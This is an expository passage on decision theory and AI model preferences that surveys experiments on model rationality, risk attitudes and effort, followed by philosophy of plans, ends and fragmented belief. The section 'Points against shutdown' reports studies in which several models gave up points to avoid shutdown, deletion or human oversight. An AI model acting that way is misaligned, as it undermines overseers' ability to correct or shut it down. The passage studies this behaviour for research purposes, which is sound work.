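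| Model | Transitive | Treats identical options alike | Unaffected by a worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |

When the two investments were identical, a model should have picked each letter half the time, but most models strongly favoured one letter. This does no harm by itself, because the investor gets the same thing either way. The last column shows a more serious weakness, similar to the slime mould's. Buchanan and Foster added a third investment worse than both of the others and measured how far the odds between the original two moved. In a single comparison, a score of 0.122 means that the odds changed by a factor of about 15, for example from 2:1 to 30:1.

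Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not. This raises a problem for Thurstone's method, which infers the size of a utility difference from how often one option is chosen over another. If adding a useless option can change that frequency so much, the ranking may survive, but the utilities used to calculate a lottery's expected utility depend on which other options are offered.

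Within these limits, the models had measurable and different attitudes to risk. Buchanan and Foster fitted the formula

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and a higher β means a stronger dislike of risk. They estimated β at about 0.003 for Qwen 3 (14B) and 0.011 for Ministral 3 (8B). Take one investment with an expected return of 8 per cent and a standard deviation of 15, and another with 12 and 35. For Qwen the first is worth 7.1 and the second 7.9, so it should take the riskier one. For Ministral the figures are 4.8 and −3.1, so it should take the safer one.

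*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that language models obeyed the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence more often when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. With reasoning turned on, the small model Qwen3-4B switched from a guaranteed sum to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payment became larger. But a model can do this by applying a textbook formula, just as people can pass economists' tests by following a simple rule. When the prompt asked the model to adopt a fearful state of mind, it almost never gambled. In one example from the paper, the model works out that it should gamble, then declines because the user wants it to show fear. That choice comes from an instruction, and the model might have followed an instruction to be brave just as readily.

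Less explicit cues also have large effects. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that every model it tested chose a premium product more often when the prompt suggested pleasure than when it suggested practical use. Calling the purchase a special treat instead of a normal one raised the rate by 248 per cent. We could defend this as we defended Maurice, by saying that a treat and a routine purchase are different outcomes. Paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account raised the rate by 36 per cent, which is harder to defend in this way.

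### Points against shutdown

In the studies so far, a model gave up nothing by answering as it did. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) set a model's preferences against a goal. They told the model to pick 1, 2 or 3 and to maximise its points, which would equal the number it picked. In five versions of the task, picking 3 would also bring something the model might want to avoid: shutdown, deletion, reduced computing power, restricted capabilities or human oversight. In a sixth, picking 2 would bring free time. Each of these consequences was set at levels from 0 to 10. The researchers put each question 50 times at each level to eight models: three from OpenAI's GPT series, including GPT-5, three versions of Anthropic's Claude and two of Google's Gemini.

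In 23 of the 48 combinations of model and category, the level had a statistically significant effect on how often the model picked 3. Some of the patterns were clear. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the threat of deletion for an extra point up to level 4 and refused from level 5. Claude 4.1 Opus ignored the threat of shutdown but avoided deletion at every level above zero. The researchers classed the change as unstable in 22 combinations and found meaningful coherence in only five.

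Their classification is probably too strict. A change counts as smooth or as a clean switch only if the frequency never reverses direction between one level and the next, so one stray answer out of 50 can disqualify it. The frequency of GPT-4o's main choice varied by 90 percentage points as the restrictions on its capabilities grew, yet the researchers classed this as a weak, unstable trade-off. They also found no trade-off in 26 combinations, but an agent that doesn't mind being shut down can coherently take the three points every time, and in doing so it follows the prompt's instructions.

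The results are therefore weaker evidence against coherence than the figure of five suggests. Models also differed sharply, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responding significantly to all five threats, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini Pro 1.5 and Claude 3.0 Opus to none. To test whether models avoided shutdown only to keep earning points in later rounds, the researchers told them that the round was the last. The changes in behaviour didn't fit that explanation well either.

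### Working for a preferred outcome

People usually try harder for something they want more. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven language models do the same: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus.

They first fitted Thurstonian utilities to each model's choices in four areas. Three were about saving various numbers of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, or animals of different species, and the fourth was about political policies. The utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 0.944, and never below 0.889. As one would expect, saving more members of the same group nearly always had a higher utility.

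The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated passages from Chinese. Each prompt described the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. The researchers gave each model pairs of prompts that differed only in this outcome, with one outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. DeepSeek, for example, ranked saving 60 giraffes near the top of the list of animals and saving one jellyfish at the bottom.

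Three other language models judged which text was better, without seeing the promised outcome. They saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. The researchers used the same procedure to test three other changes to the prompt. The table shows how often the first version in each row won, leaving out ties.

| Versions compared | First version won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6 |
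| Exhortation to perform well against none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7 |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3 |

Exhorting the models made their essays about 17 words longer and their reports on failures about 66 words longer. It also improved the essays' arguments and the translations' fluency, which shows that the models could do better and that the judges could tell. A preferred outcome made essays 0.3 words longer, which is indistinguishable from zero, and it had no reliable benefit in any of the 28 combinations of model and task.

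Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether they had missed an effect. A larger gap between the two outcomes' utilities didn't make the high-ranked side win more often. Letting the models reason before writing an essay made no difference. High-ranked outcomes also did no better than the ordinary prompt. The exhortation had easily improved on that prompt, so the models weren't already doing their best for both outcomes. Further checks on mathematics, programming and general-knowledge questions found no reliable advantage for high-ranked outcomes. In one comparison, models offered the prospect of saving 1,000 people did no better work than models offered nothing.

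The experiment can't rule out a very small effect. The judges declared ties in more than half of the 8,400 main comparisons, and at the upper end of the interval the high-ranked side wins 53.6 per cent of the rest. But an effect of that size would be trivial compared with the effect of the exhortation. Someone who knew very well what these systems say they prefer could not use that knowledge to predict how well they would write.

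### Advice, refusals and effort

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) had already tested whether the preferences of five of the most advanced models available, measured among entities, predicted their donation advice, refusals and task performance. Earlier researchers had usually told models to act in particular ways, which made it hard to separate preferences from obedience. The UK AI Security Institute, where Slama and colleagues are based, reports that two separate ways of measuring preferences gave highly consistent results. According to Zhou and Ackerman, the models' advice and refusals followed their preferences, but the effects on performance were mixed or absent.

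The fitted utilities may only describe how a model answers a certain kind of question, without motivating it to do anything. Zhou and Ackerman lean towards this view. They think their results suggest that these preferences aren't the kind of desires that would move an animal with equivalent preferences. The advice about donations is only weak evidence against it, because recommending one charity over another is close to saying which one is better. Refusals are less like the original questions, but training could explain them without preferences. Teaching a model to be wary of certain organisations could both lower their place in its ranking and make it refuse requests that involve them, in which case the ranking would predict refusals without causing them.

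Another reading is that models have preferences that affect only some kinds of behaviour. A doctor may like some of her patients much more than others and still treat them all equally well. Developers try to make models do good work whoever benefits, so preferences may be least likely to affect effort. This reading fits all the results, but it would also have fitted many others. To test it, researchers would need to predict which kinds of behaviour a preference will affect before they run the experiment. The reading also gives up much of what decision theory was meant to provide, since one set of utilities would no longer govern everything the model does.

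The third possibility is that the models had no reason to believe the offer. For a coherent agent, the extra value of trying harder for the better outcome is

Δp × c × (u(high) − u(low))

where Δp is how much the effort raises the chance of winning, and c is the agent's credence that the sponsor will pay. Suppose Δp is 0.2 and the utilities are 2 apart. If c is 0.5, the extra value is 0.2, but if c is 0.001 it is only 0.0004, and even a strong preference should make almost no difference. A model has good grounds for doubting that a prize-winning translation will save 1,000 people from a terminal illness. The preference questions don't raise this problem, because anyone can say which of two imaginary outcomes would be better.

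Like Mira's ticket, the experiment can't separate a weak desire from a strong doubt. Zhou and Ackerman's results with harmful outcomes are some evidence that doubt isn't the whole explanation, because the models' work got worse even though the sponsors who would fund those outcomes were just as imaginary. But developers had probably trained models to avoid the harms the researchers picked, and such training could make a model respond to the wording of a request without estimating whether the harm would occur.

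Asking models for their credences would help. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model how likely various possibilities are and what it would decide, then infer the preferences that best explain its decisions given those probabilities. This works only if the stated probabilities guide the decisions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests something close to this by inferring a single belief from a model's probability answers and using it to predict the model's decisions, and by inferring a belief from the decisions to predict the probability answers. More capable models were more coherent across settings, so predicting their behaviour took less information about each one. Researchers could likewise ask models how likely a sponsor is to pay, and replace the imaginary prize with something that happens within the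 conversation, such as a choice of the next task.

Other comparisons suggest that doubt isn't the only problem. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites findings that GPT-4o strongly associated men with male-dominated jobs in a word task but didn't systematically favour men when selecting people for those jobs. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to standard preference questions with their choices in strategic games. The models seemed to care more about their partner's payoff and the environment in their answers than in the games. Frey and colleagues found a similar mismatch in people's attitudes to risk.

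The newest and largest systems might behave differently. Zhou and Ackerman left them out because of the cost, and both *Utility Engineering* and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* found more coherence in more capable models. But a stronger model could give more consistent answers without its preferences having more influence on its work. A better test would be to change a preference and see what else changes. Buchanan and Foster trained a small Llama model to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices between investments closely matched the target. Researchers could similarly train a model to rank one charity above another, then check whether its refusals and the quality of its work changed as well as its advice.

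## How actions can fit together without one set of preferences

The language models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment had orderly preferences that had little effect on how well they worked. People, by contrast, often act in an orderly way without orderly preferences. A student who couldn't say how she ranks her degree against her free time still goes to lectures, does the reading and turns up for the exam. Some philosophers explain such orderly action by plans, and others by long-running ends or by separate bodies of belief for separate tasks. A proposal from AI research treats such an agent as a committee of several utility functions. None of these explanations needs a single ranking of every prospect, though expected utility theory may be able to incorporate some of them.

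### Plans

Suppose Mira has a free week in June and settles on spending it on the coast rather than in the hills. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that settling on something creates an intention, a state that we can't reduce to beliefs and desires. If Mira merely wanted to go to the coast, that would be one consideration to weigh the next time she thought about her holiday. Once she intends to go, she treats the destination as settled and works out how to get there. Her plan is partial, because it doesn't yet include a train or a hotel, but it already rules out whatever wouldn't fit, such as a room in the hills or a dental appointment that week. She also won't reopen the question of where to go unless something important changes.

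Bratman thought people need plans partly because they have little time to think. If each of the two destinations offers four dates, five hotels and three trains, Mira has 120 possible holidays. If she picks the destination and then settles the date, the hotel and the train one at a time, she considers only 14 options. This works well only if the later decisions have little effect on one another, a condition much like the one Camara's theorems impose on a coherent agent with limited time.

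Suppose the two trips are equally good, with a utility of 1 each. Mira's credences and utilities on Monday don't explain why she is still heading for the coast on Friday. But small steps soon break the tie. If on Tuesday she buys a map of the coast path that is worth 0.01 to her on the coast and nothing in the hills, the coast trip now has a utility of 1.01 and the hills trip still has 1. Expected utility theory can therefore explain almost everything she does once she has started, and her plan adds little to that explanation.

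The plan adds much more if Mira can't rank the trips, as Ines couldn't rank the egg and the album. Having a map of the coast then doesn't make Mira prefer the coast, just as an extra dollar didn't make Ines prefer the egg. Her preferences still allow her to switch to the hills, buy a map of them, and switch back the next day. She could keep switching until Friday and end up with several maps and no booking. A plan prevents this without giving her a preference for the coast.

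A defender of expected utility theory might account for the plan in Mira's utilities by saying that she gets an extra 0.05 from doing what she planned. This would make her stick to the plan, but it could also make a careless decision correct. Suppose the coast is worth 1 and the hills 0.98, and she carelessly settles on the hills. With the bonus, the hills are worth 1.03, so they are now the better option. Bratman rejected the idea that intentions create new reasons, since people can't improve an option just by deciding on it.

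Putting the plan into her credences works better. Having settled on the coast, Mira is 90 per cent sure that she will be there in June. If a room she uses is worth 1 and a room she doesn't use is worth 0, a room on the coast is worth 0.9 to her now and a room in the hills 0.1, so she books the coast. This explains the booking well and adds no strange new values. But her 90 per cent confidence is reasonable only because her decision will tend to control what she does, which the formula assumes.

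Expected utility theory can also justify her reluctance to reconsider. If another hour's thought has a 5 per cent chance of turning up a trip better by 0.1, the expected gain is 0.005, which is less than the 0.01 she would lose by spending the hour. She does well to have a habit of leaving settled questions alone. Like the mental shortcuts that Lieder and Griffiths studied, the habit spares her from working out the expected gain each time, which would likely take the hour she wanted to save. In *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* (2018), Bratman also connects keeping to plans with governing one's own life over time, which gives people a reason to follow through even when they would lose nothing by switching.

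An agent with plans needs some state that records what it has decided, lasts until the time for action and controls what it does then. If the agent plans a trip to the coast, the same state has to lead it both to book the trip and to pack for it. But this state can contain very little, because a plan to go to the coast doesn't involve attitudes to unrelated things.

### Ends that take time

*Precis of rational powers in action* (Tenenbaum 2023) summarises a theory from Tenenbaum's 2020 book. On this theory, Mira needs an action already under way, not a separate intention about the future. Decision theory starts from preferences and ends in choices, both of which an agent can have in an instant. Tenenbaum starts from things people are doing, such as baking a cake or writing a book, and derives the other things they do as means to these. His theory has only two rules. People must take sufficient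 means to what they are doing, and they must not pursue incompatible ends.

Most of these actions have gaps. Someone baking a cake turns on the oven, checks on the cat, whips the eggs, listens to the radio and then measures the flour. Listening to the radio doesn't help make the cake, but he can't listen too long if he is going to finish it. His goal is also vague, since he hasn't decided exactly how good the cake must be or how late it can be ready. One more second of the radio never makes the difference between an acceptable cake and a failure, so at each moment he may prefer to go on listening, and if he always does what he prefers, he will never bake the cake.

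Tenenbaum concludes that the baker is permitted to act against his preference at any particular moment, and must do so at some point. So someone can be rational at every moment of an afternoon but irrational over the afternoon as a whole. Hedden also thought that each choice in a bad series could be reasonable, but he would not call the person irrational over the whole afternoon, because he assesses people only at particular moments.

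In Tenenbaum's version of a puzzle devised by the philosopher Warren Quinn, a scientist permanently attaches an electric shock device to someone we can call Vera. She receives $100,000 each time she turns it up a setting, but she can never turn it down. She can barely tell neighbouring settings apart, so each increase seems like a good bargain. But at the highest settings she would be in agony and would gladly return all the money to be rid of the device.

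Her preferences run in a circle, like Tomas's. She prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on, but 0 to the top setting. Suppose there are 1,000 settings above zero. If a utility function u describes her, including the money she has made by each point, then

u(1000) − u(0) = [u(1) − u(0)] + [u(2) − u(1)] + … + [u(1000) − u(999)]

The left side is negative, so at least one of the steps on the right must be negative. According to expected utility theory, Vera is therefore wrong about at least one of the bargains. For example, if u(n) = 10n − n²/50, the best setting is 250, and moving to 251 lowers her utility by 0.02.

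Tenenbaum objects by imagining a single offer. Suppose another woman has no device, but a bad back gives her exactly the pain Vera feels at setting 250. Someone offers her $100,000 to test a cosmetic product that would raise her pain imperceptibly, to the level of setting 251. It seems absurd to call her irrational for accepting. A defender of expected utility theory could answer that this woman needs the money more, because Vera already has $25 million by setting 250. But it still seems absurd if we give her $25 million as well. If the outcomes are now the same, any utility function on which Vera should stop at 250 also implies that this woman should refuse.

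The defender might give up the precise function and say that Vera's values are vague. Perhaps we should describe her by a whole set of functions

u(n) = 10n − 5n²/k

where k, the best place to stop, can be anywhere from 200 to 300. She may then stop at any of these settings, which is closer to what Tenenbaum says. But every function in the set forbids the step from 300 to 301, so there is still a last permissible setting, and the same trouble arises there. Tenenbaum seems to be right that no ranking of the settings, precise or vague, captures both the bargain in each step and the folly of taking them all. A defender can still insist that one of the imperceptible steps is a mistake, and Vera's own preferences give her no way to find it.

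On Tenenbaum's theory, Vera has two ends, making money and having a life without much pain. She may accept the single offer because it doesn't put the second end at stake, but the series does, so she must stop at one of many permissible settings. The theory doesn't determine when she should stop, so she needs what Tenenbaum calls practical judgement, the ability to take enough steps towards a vague end without being told when. People who lack this ability can adopt a stricter intermediate policy. For example, a novelist who would always rather take today off may commit himself to writing 2,000 words a week. A policy of 300 words a day would be harder to neglect but would leave less room for anything else.

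This account is less demanding than decision theory in another way. Tenenbaum describes a journey to work on which he daydreams until his stop. At each moment he could have marked a paper, read a book or moved to a slightly better seat. If any of these had a higher utility, he fell short of decision theory's ideal, even though the journey was faultless as a way of getting to work.

Tenenbaum tries to absorb the useful parts of decision theory into his own account, instead of treating his account as part of expected utility theory. Ends can generate preferences. Someone building a house has reason to use bricks rather than straw, because bricks make a better house. Someone choosing between two walks will prefer the one that is better for exercise, scenery and company alike. People can also have an end about their ends, such as putting their children before football. For general means like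 money and health, these preferences may be precise enough for the usual expected utility calculations. Elsewhere his theory leaves much open. A singer who takes up marathon running and finds that she can't pursue both without limit must change at least one of her ends, but Tenenbaum thinks instrumental rationality doesn't determine which. Similarly, his theory explains why Mira packs but not why she wanted the trip more than the money, unless she has already decided which comes first.

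Risk needs special treatment too. During the pandemic Tenenbaum set about travelling from Toronto to Rio de Janeiro, then realised that he didn't know whether he could get there and back. From then on, he says, he could only try to travel. By this standard Mira, with her 0.2 credence in a strike, is also only trying. Some ways of trying are better because they are more likely to succeed, but how much risk to accept for a larger prize depends on further preferences that people are free to set. Tenenbaum uses the distinction between doing something and only trying to do it to defend people who switch in Allais's problem. Someone offered a certain $2,400 knows that she will make money if she takes it, whereas with the lottery she can only try to. When both options are risky, she can only try whichever she chooses. Like the appeal to regret, this distinguishes the two choices, but it relies on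 what she knows rather than how she would feel.

A person's ends can connect her acts only while she keeps those ends. Tenenbaum imagines Shifter, who sets out to find the Holy Grail, hears that a murderous rabbit guards the way, and decides that she never really wanted it. She drops every end as soon as it looks dangerous, so she never fails to take the means to an end she has. Tenenbaum accepts that she breaks no rule, but he calls her cowardice an instrumental vice because her own will limits her ability to pursue whatever ends she sets herself. Explaining acts by ends therefore requires an agent who keeps her ends when they become difficult to pursue, just as explaining them by preferences required Mira still to want to go.

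### Order in the action itself

Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* influenced much of this work, explained how actions fit together without starting from a ranking of preferences. In her example, a man moving his arm up and down is also working a pump, sending water to a house and poisoning the people who live there, in the hope that their deaths will bring down a regime. We learn this by repeatedly asking him "Why?", and each answer describes the same movement in a wider setting. She also thought that the widest description must have some point, such as pleasure or health, for us to understand the movement as an action.

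Candace Vogler applies the idea to a series of different movements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks a step is rational if it leads towards the point at which the whole action stops. A cook who goes on chopping nuts when the salad is finished has made a mistake, whatever her preferences. Vogler accepts that people have other kinds of reasons, but thinks these guide an action that must already have an order of means and ends. Michael Thompson distinguishes "I made a salad" from "I was making a salad". The second can be true even if the telephone rang and no salad was ever made, so an unfinished action can already have parts.

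This account describes very well how acts fit together, but it doesn't explain what keeps people working toward a goal. Suppose two cooks have made exactly the same movements so far, each chopping a bowl of nuts, one for a salad and the other for a cake. If a phone call interrupts them, the first will then go back to her watercress and the second to her flour. Something about each cook must account for this, and an intention of Bratman's kind is an obvious candidate. Thompson could accept that and still deny that "because I want to make a salad" refers to that intention.

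Expected utility theory starts at a later stage than this account, so the two don't really compete. A decision table lists acts and outcomes, and whoever draws it up has already decided that chopping, slicing and tossing make up the single act of making a salad. The theory can then account for the salad being better than the cake, which the order of the steps can't explain.

### Different beliefs for different tasks

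Plans and ends can connect a person's acts without a complete ranking, but in the cases so far, the same beliefs guided every step. In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), David Lewis described a time when different beliefs guided him in different situations. He thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes how such a person would behave. When asked which way is north, he points at right angles to the street if he is walking along it, but along the track if he is on the train. He still has no trouble walking from one to the other.

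Egan follows Lewis in saying that Lewis's beliefs about Princeton are fragmented, with two consistent maps that guide him in different circumstances. Egan points out that Lewis acts in one place as if he had one sensible map, and in another as if he had a different one. He doesn't hesitate at every corner or choose directions at random, as someone with a single, contradictory map might. Both of his maps show the street and the railway as parallel, so he always finds his way between them. On this account, acts in different settings fit together as far as the fragments agree.

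Fragmentation also covers cases in which people have information but fail to use it. A friend of Egan's was watching a film when a storm cut off the power to the house, so the friend went upstairs to check email on a computer that relied on the same power. Someone who slaps his forehead after doing this already knew that computers need electricity, but didn't use that knowledge when he went to check his email.

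Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, represent such people with an access table, which lists the information available to someone for each kind of task. Their example is Jack, who can say at once that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H when asked where she lives, but can't remember her name when asked who lives in apartment 23-H. If we say he believes that she lives there, we wrongly predict that he can answer both questions, and if we say he doesn't, we wrongly predict that he can answer neither.

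In the later paper *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) put a separate set of credences in each row. Their rule is that in condition c, the agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility according to P_c, the credences in the row for c. To apply this to Mira, suppose she remembers the union's ballot when she thinks about trains but not when she looks at pictures of hotels. The hotel room is non-refundable and useless in a strike, and the utilities are 1, 0.6 and 0 as before.

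| What Mira is doing | Credence in a strike | Paying | Keeping the money | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising a friend about train tickets | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Advises against |
| Booking a hotel room | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Books |

No single credence fits both choices, because her advice requires a credence above 0.4 and her booking requires one below 0.4. We can also use the table, but not a list of her choices, to predict that she will close the page if someone mentions the ballot while she is looking at hotels. If she instead valued money less when looking at hotels, she would already be taking the ballot into account, so the reminder shouldn't stop her. Elga and Rayo note that rows could contain separate values as well as separate credences. Steve would then need one row for planning holidays and another for choosing lunch.

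Information can be available for one task and not another. Elga and Rayo cite D.F., a patient with a disorder of visual recognition, who was very poor at describing or demonstrating the angle of a slot but could post a card through it without error. Cycling is a more ordinary example. To turn right, a rider usually begins by steering left. Competent cyclists do this routinely, but if asked, most would say that they steer right first.

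Tasks can't always be separated by time or place. Egan adapts an example from Robert Stalnaker in which a strong chess player gives his classmates sincere but terrible advice while playing an excellent game himself. The table would need one row for his moves and another for his advice, and both would apply at once.

This account fits expected utility theory more easily than the others do. Elga and Rayo use the ordinary rule within each row, and an agent whose table has only one row is the agent of the standard theory. They give up integration, because different rows can govern different choices, but they explain how an agent can recover some of it by thinking. In their example, Moriarty offers Dr Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence about the weather is true. The sentence amounts to saying that it is sunny and that it is windy but not sunny, so it can't be true.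 A perfectly coherent agent would see this at once. Suppose Watson starts with a credence of 0.1, which makes the bet worth 0.1 × £100 − £5 = £5. He then works through the sentence piece by piece, and in Elga and Rayo's model each piece of logic he notices becomes available in every row of his table. By the end his credence is 0, the bet is worth −£5, and he declines it.

They apply the same rule to Watson's decision to think the bet over, which they treat as one more option. They admit that this could lead to a regress, since deciding whether to think also takes thought, and that at some point he must simply start.

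Like Shah's utility function, a table can fit any behaviour if we are allowed to add a new row for every occasion. Egan wants some possible pattern of behaviour to count against the claim that beliefs produced it. Elga and Rayo want tables with enough rows to cover most of what someone does but few enough to be systematic. Mira's two rows meet these requirements, because "when thinking about trains" applies to many choices and we could check whether the next one fits. We still have to judge how many rows would be too many.

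Elga and Rayo also take no position on what mechanism underlies the rows of their table, just as some decision theorists attribute credences without describing a mechanism. The table can therefore unify behaviour without identifying its cause. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from another explanation of limited access, based on how people process stored information. Jack might have a single store of facts about his neighbours that he can search quickly by name but only slowly by apartment, much as a telephone directory is hard to search by number. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds models with fragments more promising than those that credit people with belief in impossible situations, but still calls them "a crude simplification". Such models seem good at describing who can use which information, but much less good at explaining why.

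### Committees of utility functions

Fragments take turns, but several sets of values might also act together. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, describes an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee. Each member has an ordinary utility function and can veto any change that would make the outcome worse by its own standard. Suppose two members score Ines's options like this:

| | First member | Second member |
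|---|---|---|
| Egg and a dollar (A+) | 3 | 1 |
| Egg (A) | 2 | 0 |
| Album (B) | 1 | 2 |

If the committee has the egg and the dollar (A+), the first member vetoes a swap for the album, and both veto a swap for the egg alone. A trader therefore can't get the dollar by offering the album and then the egg, as he could from Ines if she were careless. If the committee has the album, the second member vetoes both alternatives. The committee agrees to a swap only if it starts with the egg alone, when it accepts the extra dollar.

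No single utility function over these three options represents the committee's preferences. It prefers A+ to A, so A+ would need a higher number. But it has no preference between the album and either of the others, so the album would need the same number as both. Adding the members' scores gives 4 for A+, 3 for the album and 2 for A, but an agent with those totals would swap the album for A+, which the committee refuses to do.

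Wentworth shows that a committee can represent any preferences over finitely many options as long as they contain no cycles. Some preferences need more than two members, and he leaves open what happens when outcomes are uncertain. For lotteries with known odds, the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok had published an answer in 2004. If an agent's preferences satisfy suitable versions of the other axioms but not completeness, there is a set of utility functions such that

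X is at least as good as Y if and only if EUᵢ(X) ≥ EUᵢ(Y) for every function i in the set

A coin toss between A+ and the album is worth (3 + 1)/2 = 2 to the first member and (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 to the second. Compared with the egg, the toss leaves the first member no worse off and the second better off, so the committee will swap the egg for the toss, although it wouldn't swap the egg for the album.

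Like the older representation theorems, these results show how we can describe an agent, not what is inside it. Ines may have two competing concerns, or she may just never have compared eggs with albums. Wentworth's main example, a financial market, does have separate members. Each trader can refuse a deal, and which deals the market accepts depends on how wealth is spread among the traders, which outsiders can't see in the prices. He suggests that people may resemble markets in this way, and would bet that a complete map of someone's brain would reveal several negotiating systems. Nobody has such a map, so this is still a conjecture.

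He also extends the method to agents whose preferences depend on their past. Suppose someone prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. Wentworth treats "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as separate states. This makes sense if the agent has really changed on the way. But splitting states whenever a preference seems to reverse would remove any cycle, as the sunburn did for Ngo's traveller.

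Treating an agent as a committee doesn't reduce how rich its preferences must be. Each member needs a ranking of whatever the agent might be offered, so a committee of two needs two rankings where decision theory needed one. The committee has no single ranking that combines them. Expected utility theory still applies to each member, and the members' vetoes explain the rest of the agent's behavior.

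Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such a committee is stable. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which he wrote with a colleague, argues that the members can do better by making a deal. Suppose that half the time Ines's committee starts with the egg and is offered the album, and half the time it starts with the album and is offered A+. Under the veto rule it refuses both offers, so it ends up with the egg or the album equally often, which is worth an average of 1.5 to the first member and 1 to the second. Before they know which offer is coming, the members could agree that the first will let the album replace the egg and the second will let A+ replace the album. The committee would then end up with the album or A+ equally often, which is worth an average of 2 to the first member and 1.5 to the second. Both gain because the deal replaces the egg with A+ and leaves the chance of getting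 the album unchanged.

If the chance of starting with the album and being offered A+ were three times the chance of starting with the egg and being offered the album, the second member would concede too often. The members could restore the balance with a random device that made the second member concede only one time in three. After deals of this kind, a committee acts as if it ranked A+ above the album and the album above the egg, so an ordinary utility function fits its choices. The post concludes that incomplete preferences tend to become complete. This would matter for AI safety, because Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to build systems that can be shut down.

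The argument is informal, and it needs members who can foresee the offers, agree on how likely they are and bind themselves to the deal. They have to bind themselves because once the committee has the egg and someone offers the album, the first member would rather break the deal. The argument also relies on treating a gap in preferences as a refusal to trade. In the earlier example, Ines had no objection to swapping the egg for the album, or the album for A+. She could get the whole benefit by planning to accept both offers, without binding herself or coming to prefer the album to the egg. If she expected different offers, she could make a different plan, and the gap in her preferences would remain.
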